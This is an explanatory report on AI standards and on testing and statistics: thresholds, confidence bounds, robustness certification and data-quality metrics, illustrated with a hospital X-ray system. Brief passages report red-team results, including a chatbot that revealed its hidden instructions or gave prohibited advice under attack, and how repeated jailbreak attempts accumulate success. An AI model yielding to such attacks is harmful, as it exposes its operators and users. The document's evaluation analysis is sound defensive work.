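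ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes tasks by how well people understand them. Where science has established how the inputs determine the output, a model can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets functional safety requirements. A program that calculates the pressure in a tank from the temperature might qualify. But people often use AI where no such scientific model exists, and ISO/IEC note that the behaviour of learned functions is hard to explain and their performance is hard to guarantee.

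A new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to turn this work into requirements. BSI explains that the existing general functional safety standards do not fully cover safety-critical AI, which makes it harder for industries to adopt the technology. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects against failures of an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Users are to apply it together with the existing standards, so the integrity levels will presumably still come from those. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists Part 3, which contains examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

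The arrangement with a conventional safety function would suit the hospital. A simple program could move every scan that has waited two hours to the front of the queue, whether or not the X-ray system has flagged it. Engineers can specify and check that program in the usual way. As long as radiologists kept up with the front of the queue, it would limit the delay a miss can cause, though it would not find any more collapsed lungs. Each miss would then do less harm, so the hospital could reconsider how many it tolerates.

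### A threshold tied to the supplier's own claim

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a rule for generative AI that a computer can check before every release:

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − allowed degradation)

The robustness threshold is either the claimed level minus the allowed degradation or the floor, whichever is higher. The claimed level is the robustness the provider states in its technical documentation. The allowed degradation is the largest fall from that level that the provider declares tolerable. The floor is a minimum for the field, which the provider takes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. All three inputs go into the audit record with their sources so that an assessor can challenge them.

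Under the rule, a provider must keep its promises after the sale. In one of the two deployments that Paul and Nandy studied, an advisory chatbot looked up its answers in a collection of documents. The operators rebuilt the collection three times in six weeks, and the share of answers with made-up content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. A check run only when the model itself changed would have missed this increase.

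A provider that claims little can exploit the rule, however. Suppose three suppliers offer the hospital the same X-ray model, which finds 90% of collapsed lungs on portable scans. Each allows a degradation of three percentage points, but they make different claims:

| Claimed sensitivity | Claim minus degradation | Threshold with a floor of 70% | Threshold with a floor of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
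| 88% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 72% | 69% | 70% | 85% |

With a floor of 70%, the supplier that claimed 95% fails and the one that claimed 72% passes easily, although they sell the same model. The first supplier's failure is fair because it promised more than it delivered. But the supplier that claimed 72% could release an update that finds only 70% of cases, far fewer than the current readers find, and still pass. A supplier with a high claim can get the same result by declaring a degradation of 25 points.

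A supplier that makes a low claim may lose sales, which gives it a reason to aim higher. This pressure is weak if the buyer has only one supplier to choose from, or looks only at whether the product passed. The floor therefore has to protect patients, and a benchmark of what current systems achieve does not measure how much harm patients can bear. If the hospital uses the 85% it derived from its readers' performance as the floor, a low claim no longer lowers the threshold below what patients need, though a higher claim can still raise it.

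The second check in Paul and Nandy's rule confirms that the threshold is at least as high as the floor. A threshold calculated with the formula always passes, so the check is useful only if someone enters the threshold by hand.

Their case studies are weak evidence for the rule. An automated audit with their framework reproduced all twelve problems that experts had found by hand in the two deployments, and for the chatbot it took 18 hours of work instead of 72. But they report no floor, claimed level or allowed degradation for either deployment. In a test with 200 attacks, the chatbot revealed its hidden instructions in 23% of attempts and gave prohibited advice in 8%. Paul and Nandy write that both figures exceeded the threshold, but the threshold is a minimum pass rate, so they presumably mean that the pass rates of 77% and 92% were too low. The chatbot's operators had never tested it against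 attacks, so it is unclear what claimed level the formula could have used. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the values currently rest on expert judgement.

### Acceptable risk in the draft European standard

The draft European standard prEN 18228, released for comment in May as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), would require providers of AI systems to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it specifies no acceptable levels. It has one process for setting criteria for residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures, and another for overall residual risk. The X-ray supplier could use both, setting a minimum of 85% on portable scans to limit one particular risk and a maximum of 200 misses in total to limit the overall risk.

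The definitions in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry that reproduces part of the draft, indicate that such criteria should reflect both the risk and what society accepts. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, which need not be a number. An acceptable risk is one that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and a supplier's engineers can't learn those values from test results. The draft describes consultation, including with people the system may harm, as useful for defining the criteria. It also names representatives, such as advocacy groups, who can speak for them. Patients in intensive care can rarely answer a questionnaire, but a patients' group could tell the supplier what it thinks of a limit that allows 92 misses among 200 patients.

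The standard's text may still change. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German public can comment until 11 November 2026, and iTeh Standards lists a publication date of 30 March 2027. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, a provider could gain a presumption of conformity while using acceptability criteria that it set itself. This leaves open whether an outside body should set limits for the public. A companion standard on accuracy and robustness was still being drafted in January 2026, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect that it will also leave the hardest choices to providers.

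The draft's idea of harm is also wider than the hospital's, because it includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person suffers no loss and never notices, as can happen with covert surveillance. Some of this interference is hard to count, and a supplier cannot simply add it to missed diagnoses. The draft also recognises absolute rights, which nobody may infringe under any circumstances, so a supplier cannot set a tolerated total above zero for them and divide it among conditions.

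## Testing whether a robustness threshold has been met

The hospital requires the X-ray system to find at least 85% of collapsed lungs on portable scans, the share its current readers find. To test this, staff run the system on 200 portable scans that show a collapsed lung, and it flags 176 of them, or 88%. This is above the threshold, but the hospital needs to know how the system will do on future patients, and it might have flagged 170 or 182 of another 200 scans.

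### Allowing for chance

A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find 176 or more of the 200 cases in about one test in seven. Even a system with a true sensitivity of 82%, lower than the current readers', would score at least 85% in about one test in six. A hospital that accepted any score above the threshold would therefore buy some inadequate systems.

To reduce this risk, the hospital can calculate a lower confidence bound. It looks for the sensitivity p at which a result as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time:

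probability of finding 176 or more of 200 cases at sensitivity p = 0.05

The one-sided 95% lower bound on the system's sensitivity is 83.5%. If the hospital calculated such a bound in every test it ran, the bound would be above the true sensitivity in at most 5% of them. The system fails because 83.5% is below the required 85%. A system with the same observed sensitivity of 88%, but tested on 800 cases and finding 704, would have a lower bound of 85.9% and pass.

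The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, calculates confidence bounds for a true rate from test results. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters* (Scholz, 2007) derives the bounds and calls them exact because they hold at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever the true rate is. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) examines the drawback, which is a wider margin of error or a larger test. Approximate methods give narrower 95% intervals that contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, but less often for some true rates.

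A failed test does not prove that the system is worse than the readers. It may only mean that the test was too small, as the following figures show:

| | 200 cases | 800 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest cases the system must find to pass | 179 (89.5%) | 697 (87.1%) |
| Chance of passing with a true sensitivity of 85% | About 4% | About 5% |
| Chance of passing with a true sensitivity of 90% | About 65% | Over 99% |

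The larger test mainly benefits the supplier of a good system, because a good system would fail a smaller one about a third of the time. But a hospital with 200 portable cases a year would need four years to collect 800, so it may have to pool its scans with other hospitals.

Makers of software for this task already use such bounds. In one US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, the lower bound on a product's sensitivity had to exceed 85%. The measured sensitivity was 88.92%, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 85.60%. These figures are consistent with a test in which the software found 305 of 343 cases and the maker calculated the interval with an approximate method. The Clopper–Pearson method would give a lower bound of about 85.1%, which would still pass, but very narrowly. For another product listed by Innolitics, the lower bound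 only had to exceed 80%.

Both makers used two-sided intervals with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which is stricter than the hospital's one-sided 5%. A criterion should specify the method and the confidence level, because either can change the result in a close case.

A small test can be enough for a system that is well above the threshold. According to the FDA's 2023 summary for qXR-PTX-PE, the software found 190 of 201 collapsed lungs, and the lower bound of the confidence interval was 90.42%.

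But the hospital's minimum applies to portable scans, so an overall figure may not show whether it has been met. The FDA's 2024 summary for SmartChest reports a sensitivity of 92.7% in a test with 300 patients. The test included 115 front-to-back images, the view that portable scanners usually produce, but the summary gives no separate sensitivity for them. US rules for this type of software, as reproduced by Innolitics, require enough test cases to calculate a confidence interval for each important subset, including subsets defined by how staff took the image. A buyer can ask the supplier for the subset results.

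### When a test finds no failures

Some thresholds are so strict that a good system should pass the whole test without a failure. Even then, the failure rate may not be zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When the rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

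To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the tester would then need about 4,700 trials. For a limit of one in a billion, which aircraft designers use for catastrophic failures, the tester needs about 3 billion trials without a failure.

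A computer that processed 1,000 images a second could finish 3 billion in five weeks, but the hospital sees only 2,000 collapsed lungs a year, so it would need 1.5 million years to collect that many scans. Altered copies of existing scans do not solve the problem. Making 30 versions of each of 100 scans produces 3,000 images, but if failures depend mainly on the patient's anatomy, the test provides little more evidence than 100 trials, which support a bound no tighter than 3%.

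Ordinary testing cannot establish that a learned system fails only once in a billion uses. One option is to add a separate safeguard. If the system and the safeguard each fail in one case in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, both fail in one case in a million. The tester could check each rate with about 3,000 trials, but would also need evidence that the failures are unrelated, since a badly blurred scan might cause both to fail. A formal proof can cover rare failures, but only within a defined set of inputs. The remaining option is to extrapolate from common results to rare ones, which requires an assumption about how the results are distributed.

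### Passing in one of many conditions

Suppose a supplier tests its system under 20 conditions, such as 20 models of scanner, and sells it for every condition in which it passes. If the system is inadequate in all 20 and has a 5% chance of passing each test, the chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A hospital that owns that scanner would see a valid test report with a lower bound above 85%, and could not tell that the pass was due to luck without seeing the other 19 results. The same calculation applies to a supplier that tests one inadequate model 20 times on fresh cases and submits the best result, so the contract should require a record of every test.

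The supplier can keep the chance of any false pass across all conditions at or below 5% by dividing that 5% by the number of conditions, a method known as the Bonferroni correction. With 20 conditions, each test may pass an inadequate system only 0.25% of the time. The 5% limit holds even if the results for different conditions are related. With 200 cases per condition, the system would have to find 184 of them instead of 179.

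A hospital that requires a system to pass in all 20 conditions doesn't need the correction for multiple tests, because a system that is inadequate in even one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But good systems will often fail this requirement. A system with a 95% chance of passing each test would pass all 20 only 36% of the time, assuming the results are independent. The hospital can address this by testing more cases per condition or dropping conditions that don't matter in use.

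### Attacks that are too weak

A confidence bound accounts for chance in the choice of test cases, but not for a test attack weaker than the one a real attacker would use.

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a set limit. Suppose one attack causes errors on images 1 to 30 of a set of 100, and another causes errors on images 21 to 50. A supplier that ran only one of the attacks could report a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker with both would reduce it to 50%. Testing a million images with the first attack alone would give a very precise estimate of accuracy against that attack, but would still overstate accuracy against an attacker who has both.

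Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four. They found models on which some of the attacks failed badly while at least one worked well. They also fixed the attacks' settings in advance, so a tester cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

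Even this combination gives only an upper estimate of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the public ranking RobustBench lists each defended model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy estimate from any evaluation. A later attack can lower the second figure even if the model hasn't changed.

AutoAttack remains in use for image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies it to 1,024 images per model, with several limits on how much the attack can change each image. The paper also cites a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues advise testers to use varied attacks, adapt them to the defence, and check that more computing time would not produce more errors.

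A criterion for robust accuracy should name the attacks to be used, how much they may change the input and how much computing power they may use. It should also require an attack designed by someone who knows how the defence works. A system that passes has been shown to withstand only those attacks, and the buyer should expect its robust accuracy to fall as attackers improve.

### Repeated attempts

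An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A supplier could truthfully say that its system blocks 99% of attacks, even though a patient attacker would probably get through within an afternoon. To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts below 5%, the system would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 1,950. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 5,800 independent attempts, all of them blocked.

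Real attempts are often not independent, so the table can't replace a measurement. Suppose a tester tries to make a chatbot break each of 100 rules, and 1% of first attempts succeed. If the chatbot has a 1% chance of breaking each rule on every attempt, it will have broken about 63 rules after 100 attempts on each. If it always breaks one rule and never breaks the other 99, it will still have broken only one. An attacker who learns from failed attempts may do better than the table suggests.

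Some recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give the attack success rate for several numbers of attempts, such as one, ten and 100. Buyers can choose the figure that fits their intended use. A service that locks an account after ten suspicious requests may need only the figure for ten, if attackers can't open new accounts.

### A certificate for an acceptable failure probability

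*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a two-stage procedure for certifying AI systems against a numerical limit. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of a specified failure and the range of perturbations that the system must withstand. The developer then estimates the failure rate within that range and calculates an upper bound on it. The system passes only if this bound does not exceed the authority's limit.

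The first stage keeps the developer from choosing a threshold that it already expects to meet. Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. They do not specify how the authority should decide, but insist that it publish the limit before the test.

The second stage requires no access to the model's internals. It uses RoMA, a method Levy and Katz (2021) developed to estimate failures too rare to count. The tester makes about 1,000 randomly altered copies of an image and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often they would exceed a set limit. In one example, the values averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A limit of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations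 above the average, which implies a failure rate of about 4%.

RoMA gives a result only if the values follow a normal distribution, either initially or after a mathematical transformation. When Levy and Katz tested 10,000 small photographs, the values were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of them before any transformation. RoMA gave no result for 18% of the images in one experiment and about 10% in another because their values still did not fit after the transformation.

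Even a good fit provides little evidence about very rare failures. A rate of one in a billion corresponds to six standard deviations, far beyond what a sample of 1,000 is likely to include. If one alteration in 10,000 made the model fail abruptly, 1,000 samples would miss it about 90% of the time, and the fitted curve might not reveal it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead evaluators to certify an unsafe system.

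They also cite a comparison with exact calculations as evidence that RoMA is accurate. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) reports that RoMA's estimates for six small artificial networks were within one percentage point of the exact values. But the true failure rates ranged from about 10% to 95%. For the most robust of the six, the exact rate was 10.60% and RoMA's estimate was 9.64%. An error of that size doesn't matter when the limit is 15%, but the comparison is no evidence that RoMA can test a limit of one in a billion. The researchers also tried five networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where failures were rarer, but the exact method had not finished after 24 hours, so they had no exact values to compare with RoMA's estimates.

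RoMA assesses one image at a time. To cover a whole category, such as all photographs of ships, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) averages the results for many images and adds a margin of error. Tests on 100 images in each of ten categories gave average robustness scores between 99.52% and 99.91%. The margin was five percentage points, so these results are compatible with a failure rate of about 5%.

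The method also counts only images that the model classifies correctly before any alteration. The model in the gRoMA experiment classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and the robustness scores don't reflect its errors on the rest. A hospital that relied on such a certificate would still need a separate minimum for sensitivity on unaltered scans.

The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. For scores that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the number of images needed for a margin t and a permitted chance of error α is

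n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²)

Levy and Perl suggest using this formula to plan a test for a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence, but they do not give the resulting sample size. It is about 2.3 billion billion images, roughly 500 million times as many as a direct test without failures would need at the same confidence. The gRoMA experiment assumed a narrower range of scores, which reduces the number of images but adds another assumption about how the scores are distributed. Levy and Perl note that the inequality is conservative and that safe systems may fail the test because of it.

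Their case study is an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians. They set the limit at one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The hospital makes a similar division for standard and portable scanners. They report no tested model, images or failure rate. They also do not explain how to convert a failure rate per altered image into one per hour, which matters because a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. The case study therefore shows how an authority might organise such a test, but gives no evidence that any braking system could pass it.

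A hospital could use the two stages without RoMA. An outside body would set the 85% minimum, and the hospital would test the model on real portable scans and calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound. For a minimum of this size, the hospital would need a few hundred cases and would not have to assume a normal distribution.

### When use differs from the test

Any such bound, whether from RoMA or Clopper–Pearson, is valid only if the test inputs resemble those in use. If the hospital tests scans from its old portable machines and then replaces them, the bound applies only to scans from the old machines. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a material change in conditions immediately invalidates the certified failure rate, and that the certificate does not cover unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks.

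One proposal is to add a monitor that checks during use whether conditions are still within the certified range. If a car's monitor detected extreme weather, for example, it would trigger a manoeuvre that reduces the risk as far as possible. The developer would also have to repeat the certification after a material update or a change in the intended conditions.

Monitoring for scans outside the certified range is sensible, but the monitor can fail too. Suppose 1% of scans fall outside the range and the monitor catches 99% of them. One scan in 10,000 then reaches the system unnoticed. If the system fails on a tenth of those, it fails on one scan in 100,000, which is 10,000 times a certified limit of one in a billion. Gradual changes, such as an ageing detector that makes images slightly noisier each month, may be especially hard to catch. The monitor therefore needs its own criterion. The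 hospital could test it on scans from unfamiliar machines and require it to send a minimum share of them to a human reader.

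## How ISO/IEC 5259 measures the quality of training data

The tests described so far examine the finished X-ray system. Its supplier also has to decide whether the training scans and labels are good enough. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), provides the standards for this decision and applies to any organisation and any kind of data.

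Part 1 of ISO/IEC 5259 is an overview with terminology and examples. Part 2 contains a quality model, measures and guidance on reporting. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and Part 4 is a process framework that describes common ways of organising the work. Part 5 is a governance framework for the people who direct an organisation. Part 5 was still a draft when Part 3 came out in July 2024, but ISO now sells all five parts as a package. A sixth part, on displaying data quality visually, was a committee draft at the end of 2024.

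Only the previews are free. The preview of Part 2's final draft covers the definitions and most of the quality model but ends before the formulas. The preview of Part 3 ends early in the requirements. The edition of Part 2 that ISO/IEC published in November 2024 has the same scope and table of contents as the final draft.

### Characteristics and measures

A data quality characteristic is a category of properties that affect quality, such as completeness. Part 2 takes most of its characteristics from ISO/IEC 25012, a general data quality model from 2008. That model concerns data stored in a structured format, such as a customer database. Machine learning also depends on how a whole collection is composed, so Part 2 adds characteristics for data sets:

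| Group | Characteristics in Part 2 |
|---|---|
| Inherent in the data | Accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness |
| Dependent on both the data and the computer system | Accessibility, compliance, efficiency, precision, traceability, understandability |
| Dependent on the computer system | Availability, portability, recoverability |
| Added for analytics and machine learning | Auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity, timeliness |

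The table has 23 entries. Natale (2024), in *Data and Dataset Quality for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists 15 characteristics in the older model and nine additions, a total of 24, but Part 2 leaves out confidentiality.

The measures come largely from ISO/IEC 25024, *Measurement of data quality* (2015), a companion to the older model. Natale, a member of a European working group on AI standards, counts 63 measures in it. Part 2 adopts 42 of them, some adapted for AI, and adds new ones for data sets.

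ISO/IEC 5259 builds a quality measure from quality measure elements. An element, such as the number of labels that match a reference, consists of a property and a method for quantifying it. A measurement function combines the elements, for example by dividing the number of matching labels by the number of labels checked.

One characteristic can have several measures. For balance, Natale names measures that concern image resolution, the number of images and label proportions. A supplier could therefore call its X-rays "balanced" because they have similar resolutions, even if hardly any show a collapsed lung.

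### Five measures on ten scans

Suppose the X-ray supplier examines ten scans from its training file. Each record must contain the scanner type, the patient's age and a label. A panel of radiologists has reread the scans to provide a reference.

| Scan | Scanner | Age | Label in the file | Panel's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 34 | Clear | Clear |
| 2 | Standard | 61 | Clear | Clear |
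| 3 | Standard | 47 | Clear | Clear |
| 4 | Standard | 70 | Clear | Clear |
| 5 | Standard | 58 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 6 | Standard | 29 | Clear | Clear |
| 7 | Standard | 72 | Clear | Clear |
| 8 | Standard | 45 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 9 | Portable | Missing | Clear | Collapsed |
| 10 | Portable | Missing | Clear | Clear |

ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a free technical report from the European standards body for telecommunications, gives the formulas for the first three measures below. The other two formulas are simple ways to calculate balance and representativeness, and may differ from those in Part 2.

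label accuracy = labels that match the reference ÷ labels checked = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%

completeness = values present ÷ values required = 28 ÷ 30 = 93.3%

coverage = categories present ÷ categories required = 2 ÷ 2 = 100%

balance = scans with the rarer label ÷ scans with the commoner label = 2 ÷ 8 = 25%

Representativeness compares the data with the place of use. For each type of scanner, the supplier takes the smaller of two shares, the one in the data and the one in the hospital, and adds up the results. If half of the hospital's scans come from portable scanners, the calculation is

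representativeness = 0.5 (standard) + 0.2 (portable) = 70%

In a hospital where only a tenth of the scans are portable, the same ten scans would score 0.8 + 0.1, or 90%. The supplier cannot state this figure without naming the hospital. Coverage is 100% in both cases because it measures only whether each type of scanner occurs at all.

The one wrong label is on scan 9, the only portable scan with a collapsed lung, and both missing ages are also from portable scans. The supplier would see this only if it calculated label accuracy and completeness separately for each type of scanner.

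If the ten scans are a random sample from a larger file, the result also depends on chance. With 9 correct labels out of 10, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower bound of about 61% for the share of correct labels in the whole file. The 2015 standard excludes the statistical significance of random samples from its scope. Natale describes the approach in Part 2 as mainly deterministic, though he expects later versions could add statistical methods. As with the draft on robustness, the supplier has to add its own rule on the margin of error.

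Raising a file's score on one measure can lower its score on another. In the hospital from the earlier calculations, 2% of scans show a collapsed lung. A training file with the same proportion would be fully representative in its labels, but its balance would be only 2 ÷ 98, or about 2%. A file with equal numbers of both labels would have a balance of 100%, but its representativeness would fall to 0.02 + 0.5, or 52%. The supplier may reasonably want balance in the training data, so that it includes enough collapsed lungs, and representativeness in the data used to estimate how many false alarms the hospital will get. If a rule required at least 90% on both measures, no file could pass.

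### From a need to a target value

Neither preview contains a target value, and the series is unlikely to set one. In the 2015 standard, ISO/IEC explain that they define no ranges of values for rating quality, because these depend on each system's context and its users' needs. Part 2 builds on that standard. Part 3, according to ISO/IEC, "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". The paid chapters of Part 2 could still recommend a value for a particular measure, but a value meant for every use would contradict the model.

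In that model, a data quality requirement describes properties of the data along with acceptance criteria that relate to the intended use. The criteria may be numerical or qualitative, and the organisation chooses them. Put together, the terms in Parts 2 and 3 give the X-ray supplier the following steps:

1. Describe the data usage scope, which is how and where the data will serve. Here they train a network to flag collapsed lungs on standard and portable scans.
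2. Identify whom or what the quality of the data affects, such as patients and radiologists.
3. Select the characteristics and measures that matter for this use, such as label accuracy and representativeness.
4. Write the requirements. One might be that the panel agrees with at least 97% of the labels on portable scans.
5. Draw up a data quality plan that assigns processes and resources to these objectives.
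6. Measure the data and make a data quality claim, a statement of how far they satisfy each requirement.

The supplier also has to decide when to measure. Part 2 allows the target data (the data under examination) to be raw or already processed. A file may arrive with 500 duplicate scans and have none after cleaning, so a supplier that measured only the cleaned file would learn little about the hospital that sent it.

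Suppose the panel agrees with only 94% of the labels. Part 3 requires the organisation to have processes for analysing, resolving and closing such an issue, to document the outcome, and to escalate or delegate any issue it can't close. The supplier could have radiologists relabel the scans. It could also limit the project to standard scanners, since a note in Part 3 counts a narrower scope as a possible resolution. Narrowing the scope is honest if the manual and the contract change too, but a hospital that ordered a system for both types of scanner would no longer get what it needs.

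ISO/IEC also intend Part 3 for agreements between an organisation that holds data and one that wants to use them. For example, a hospital and a company that trains models on its scans could agree on the 97% threshold before the hospital shares any files. Each side would then know which labels the panel will check and what happens if too many are wrong.

These rules require the organisation to define its processes, document its activities and provide enough resources, so an auditor has something to examine. But like the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, they don't stop a supplier from setting a target that is too easy. A buyer therefore has to judge the target itself, which may need to differ between data sources.

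### Where integrity appears

The 23 characteristics in Part 2 do not include integrity in the sense of protection against alteration, though some are related to it. Traceability and auditability concern the records that an investigator would need after an alteration, and Natale mentions provenance as an example of what supports credibility. Recoverability matters when the supplier has to restore an earlier copy. An early ISO/IEC description of Part 2 mentions data poisoning, but only as a subject of another technical report.

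The other parts cover control over changes more fully. Part 3 has chapters on configuration management, change management, supply chains and data-processing tools. A supplier could use these to decide who may edit a label and which version of the file goes into training. ETSI quotes Part 4's definition of data integrity, under which data keep a complete and accurate lineage (provenance) from source to consumption. The definition does not include a test for whether somebody has changed a file.

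ETSI does list integrity as a metric and defines it broadly, as data remaining unaltered, complete and trustworthy. But the formula does not measure alteration:

integrity score = (completeness + accuracy + consistency) ÷ 3

Accuracy here means the share of values that have a permitted format and lie in the expected range. In the ten X-ray records, every value that is present is permitted and no record contradicts another, so the score is (93.3 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3, or 97.8%. If an intruder changed the label of scan 5 from "collapsed" to "clear", the score would stay the same, because "clear" is a permitted label.

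Unlike a checksum, none of the three components compares the file with an earlier state. A contract that requires "an ETSI integrity score of at least 95%" would therefore include no check for alteration.

ETSI also attributes to ISO/IEC 25012 a definition of integrity that excludes unauthorised changes. Integrity is not among the 15 characteristics Natale lists for the standard, so anyone using the definition in a contract should first check it against the standard's text.

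### ETSI's 18 metrics on real data

ETSI's report is more practical to use than Part 2 because anyone can read its formulas and recalculate its examples. It defines 18 metrics, including label quality, lineage, anonymity and confidentiality. ETSI recommends turning the definitions into a technical specification and developing standard test methods. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the working group also built an open-source tool that scores any data set against the 18 metrics.

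ETSI stresses that, besides the data, such a tool needs true values or known physical limits to measure accuracy, and system logs to measure delays. The tool can count the missing ages in the ten X-ray records from the data alone, but it can't determine that scan 9 shows a collapsed lung unless someone supplies the panel's reading.

ETSI tried the metrics on two public data sets. The first contains 20,631 rows of simulated sensor readings from 100 aircraft engines. It had no missing values, and one temperature sensor scored 100% for accuracy. ETSI based that score on 192 readings from one engine, all of which were within three standard deviations of their average. This is a reasonable way to find isolated errors, but it would miss a sensor that always read one degree too high, because the average would be too high by the same amount.

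The same sensor's readings got a perfect score even though their unit is unclear. ETSI gives the expected range as 640–645 °C in the accuracy assessment but as 640–645 °R in the integrity assessment. °R stands for degrees Rankine, and 640 °R is about 82 °C. The readings fall within the range whichever unit is assumed, so the range check can't be used to tell which is right. The unclear units did lower the traceability score, which was 75% because the documentation met three of four requirements.

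The second data set describes 32,561 people from the US census of 1994 and is a common source of practice data for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. The results varied far more:

| Metric | Result | What the team checked |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | Missing values in all 14 columns |
| Uniqueness | 99.93% | Records that match in every column |
| Consistency | 100% | Two rules, such as no husbands who have never married |
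| Label quality | 100% | Income labels of 153 people with large capital gains |
| Coverage | 100% | Presence of five racial categories |
| Confidentiality | 0% | Masking or encryption of sensitive fields |
| Anonymity | 100% risk for some people | Whether age, race, sex and country single someone out |
| Representation bias | 0.36 | Share of high earners among women divided by the share among men |

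Several of the good scores are based on little evidence. The label check covered fewer than 0.5% of the records, all for people whose capital gains alone put them above $50,000, so it could not reveal wrong labels among ordinary employees. Columns with no gaps raise the average completeness score, but about 5.6% of the values for occupation are missing.

The bad scores also need interpretation. A confidentiality score of 0% would be alarming for a hospital's patient files, but the census data are a public research set. The anonymity result is more worrying because anyone can download the records.

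ETSI notes that people often take a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible bias, and Markovic reports the gap between men and women as a warning sign. The ratio shows that a model trained on these data may learn to predict low incomes for women. However, it is of little use for judging representation, because it compares incomes and not the number of people in each group. Women make up only 33% of the records, far below their share of the population. Including every woman twice would raise their share to almost 50% but leave the ratio at 0.36. Coverage does not reveal the shortage of women either, because the team applied it only to race.

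ETSI sets no general pass marks and requires users to add thresholds for each field, among other information. It suggests giving more weight to reliability and timeliness for industrial data, and to bias and anonymity for data about people.

### The European draft on data sets

CEN/CENELEC's draft European standard prEN 18284, *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, will add further measures. According to its abstract, it contains guidance and requirements for creating and managing data sets, from design choices to collection and preparation. It covers training, validation and test data for any AI technology, and defines metrics and a method for assessing characteristics such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

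These four closely follow the wording of Article 10 of the AI Act, whereas Part 2 is based on a general model of data quality that predates the Act. The abstract mentions neither target values nor protection against alteration. In its guide to Article 10, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, lists both the 5259 series and a draft on the quality and governance of data sets as references. A supplier that has already measured its data under Part 2 may be able to reuse many of the results, but would have to compare the formulas first.

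### What an average hides

A manager can combine 18 results into one score, which makes it easier to compare two versions of a file or track quality from month to month. But in an average, good results on some measures offset a bad result on another, even if that bad result makes the data unsuitable for its users.

ETSI's example shows that the integrity score, which is an average, can be high even when most records have faults. The example has ten customer records with five fields each. One customer is listed as 150 years old, two records lack an age, one repeats another customer's details, and there are several invalid entries. Six of the ten records have at least one fault, but the integrity score is 91%.

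Similarly, six of the census results are percentages for which 100% is best, and they average 83% even though one is 0%.

An average can even reward a supplier for damaging its data. Suppose the X-ray supplier deletes the two records without an age. These are the portable scans:

| Measure | All ten scans | Eight scans after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 93.3% | 100% |
| Label accuracy | 90% | 100% |
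| Balance | 25% | 33.3% |
| Representativeness, if half the hospital's scans are portable | 70% | 50% |
| Average | 69.6% | 70.8% |

The average rises even though the file no longer contains any portable scans. If the supplier also included coverage, which drops from 100% to 50%, the average would fall from 75.7% to 66.7%. The supplier's choice of measures therefore determines whether the deletion raises or lowers the score.

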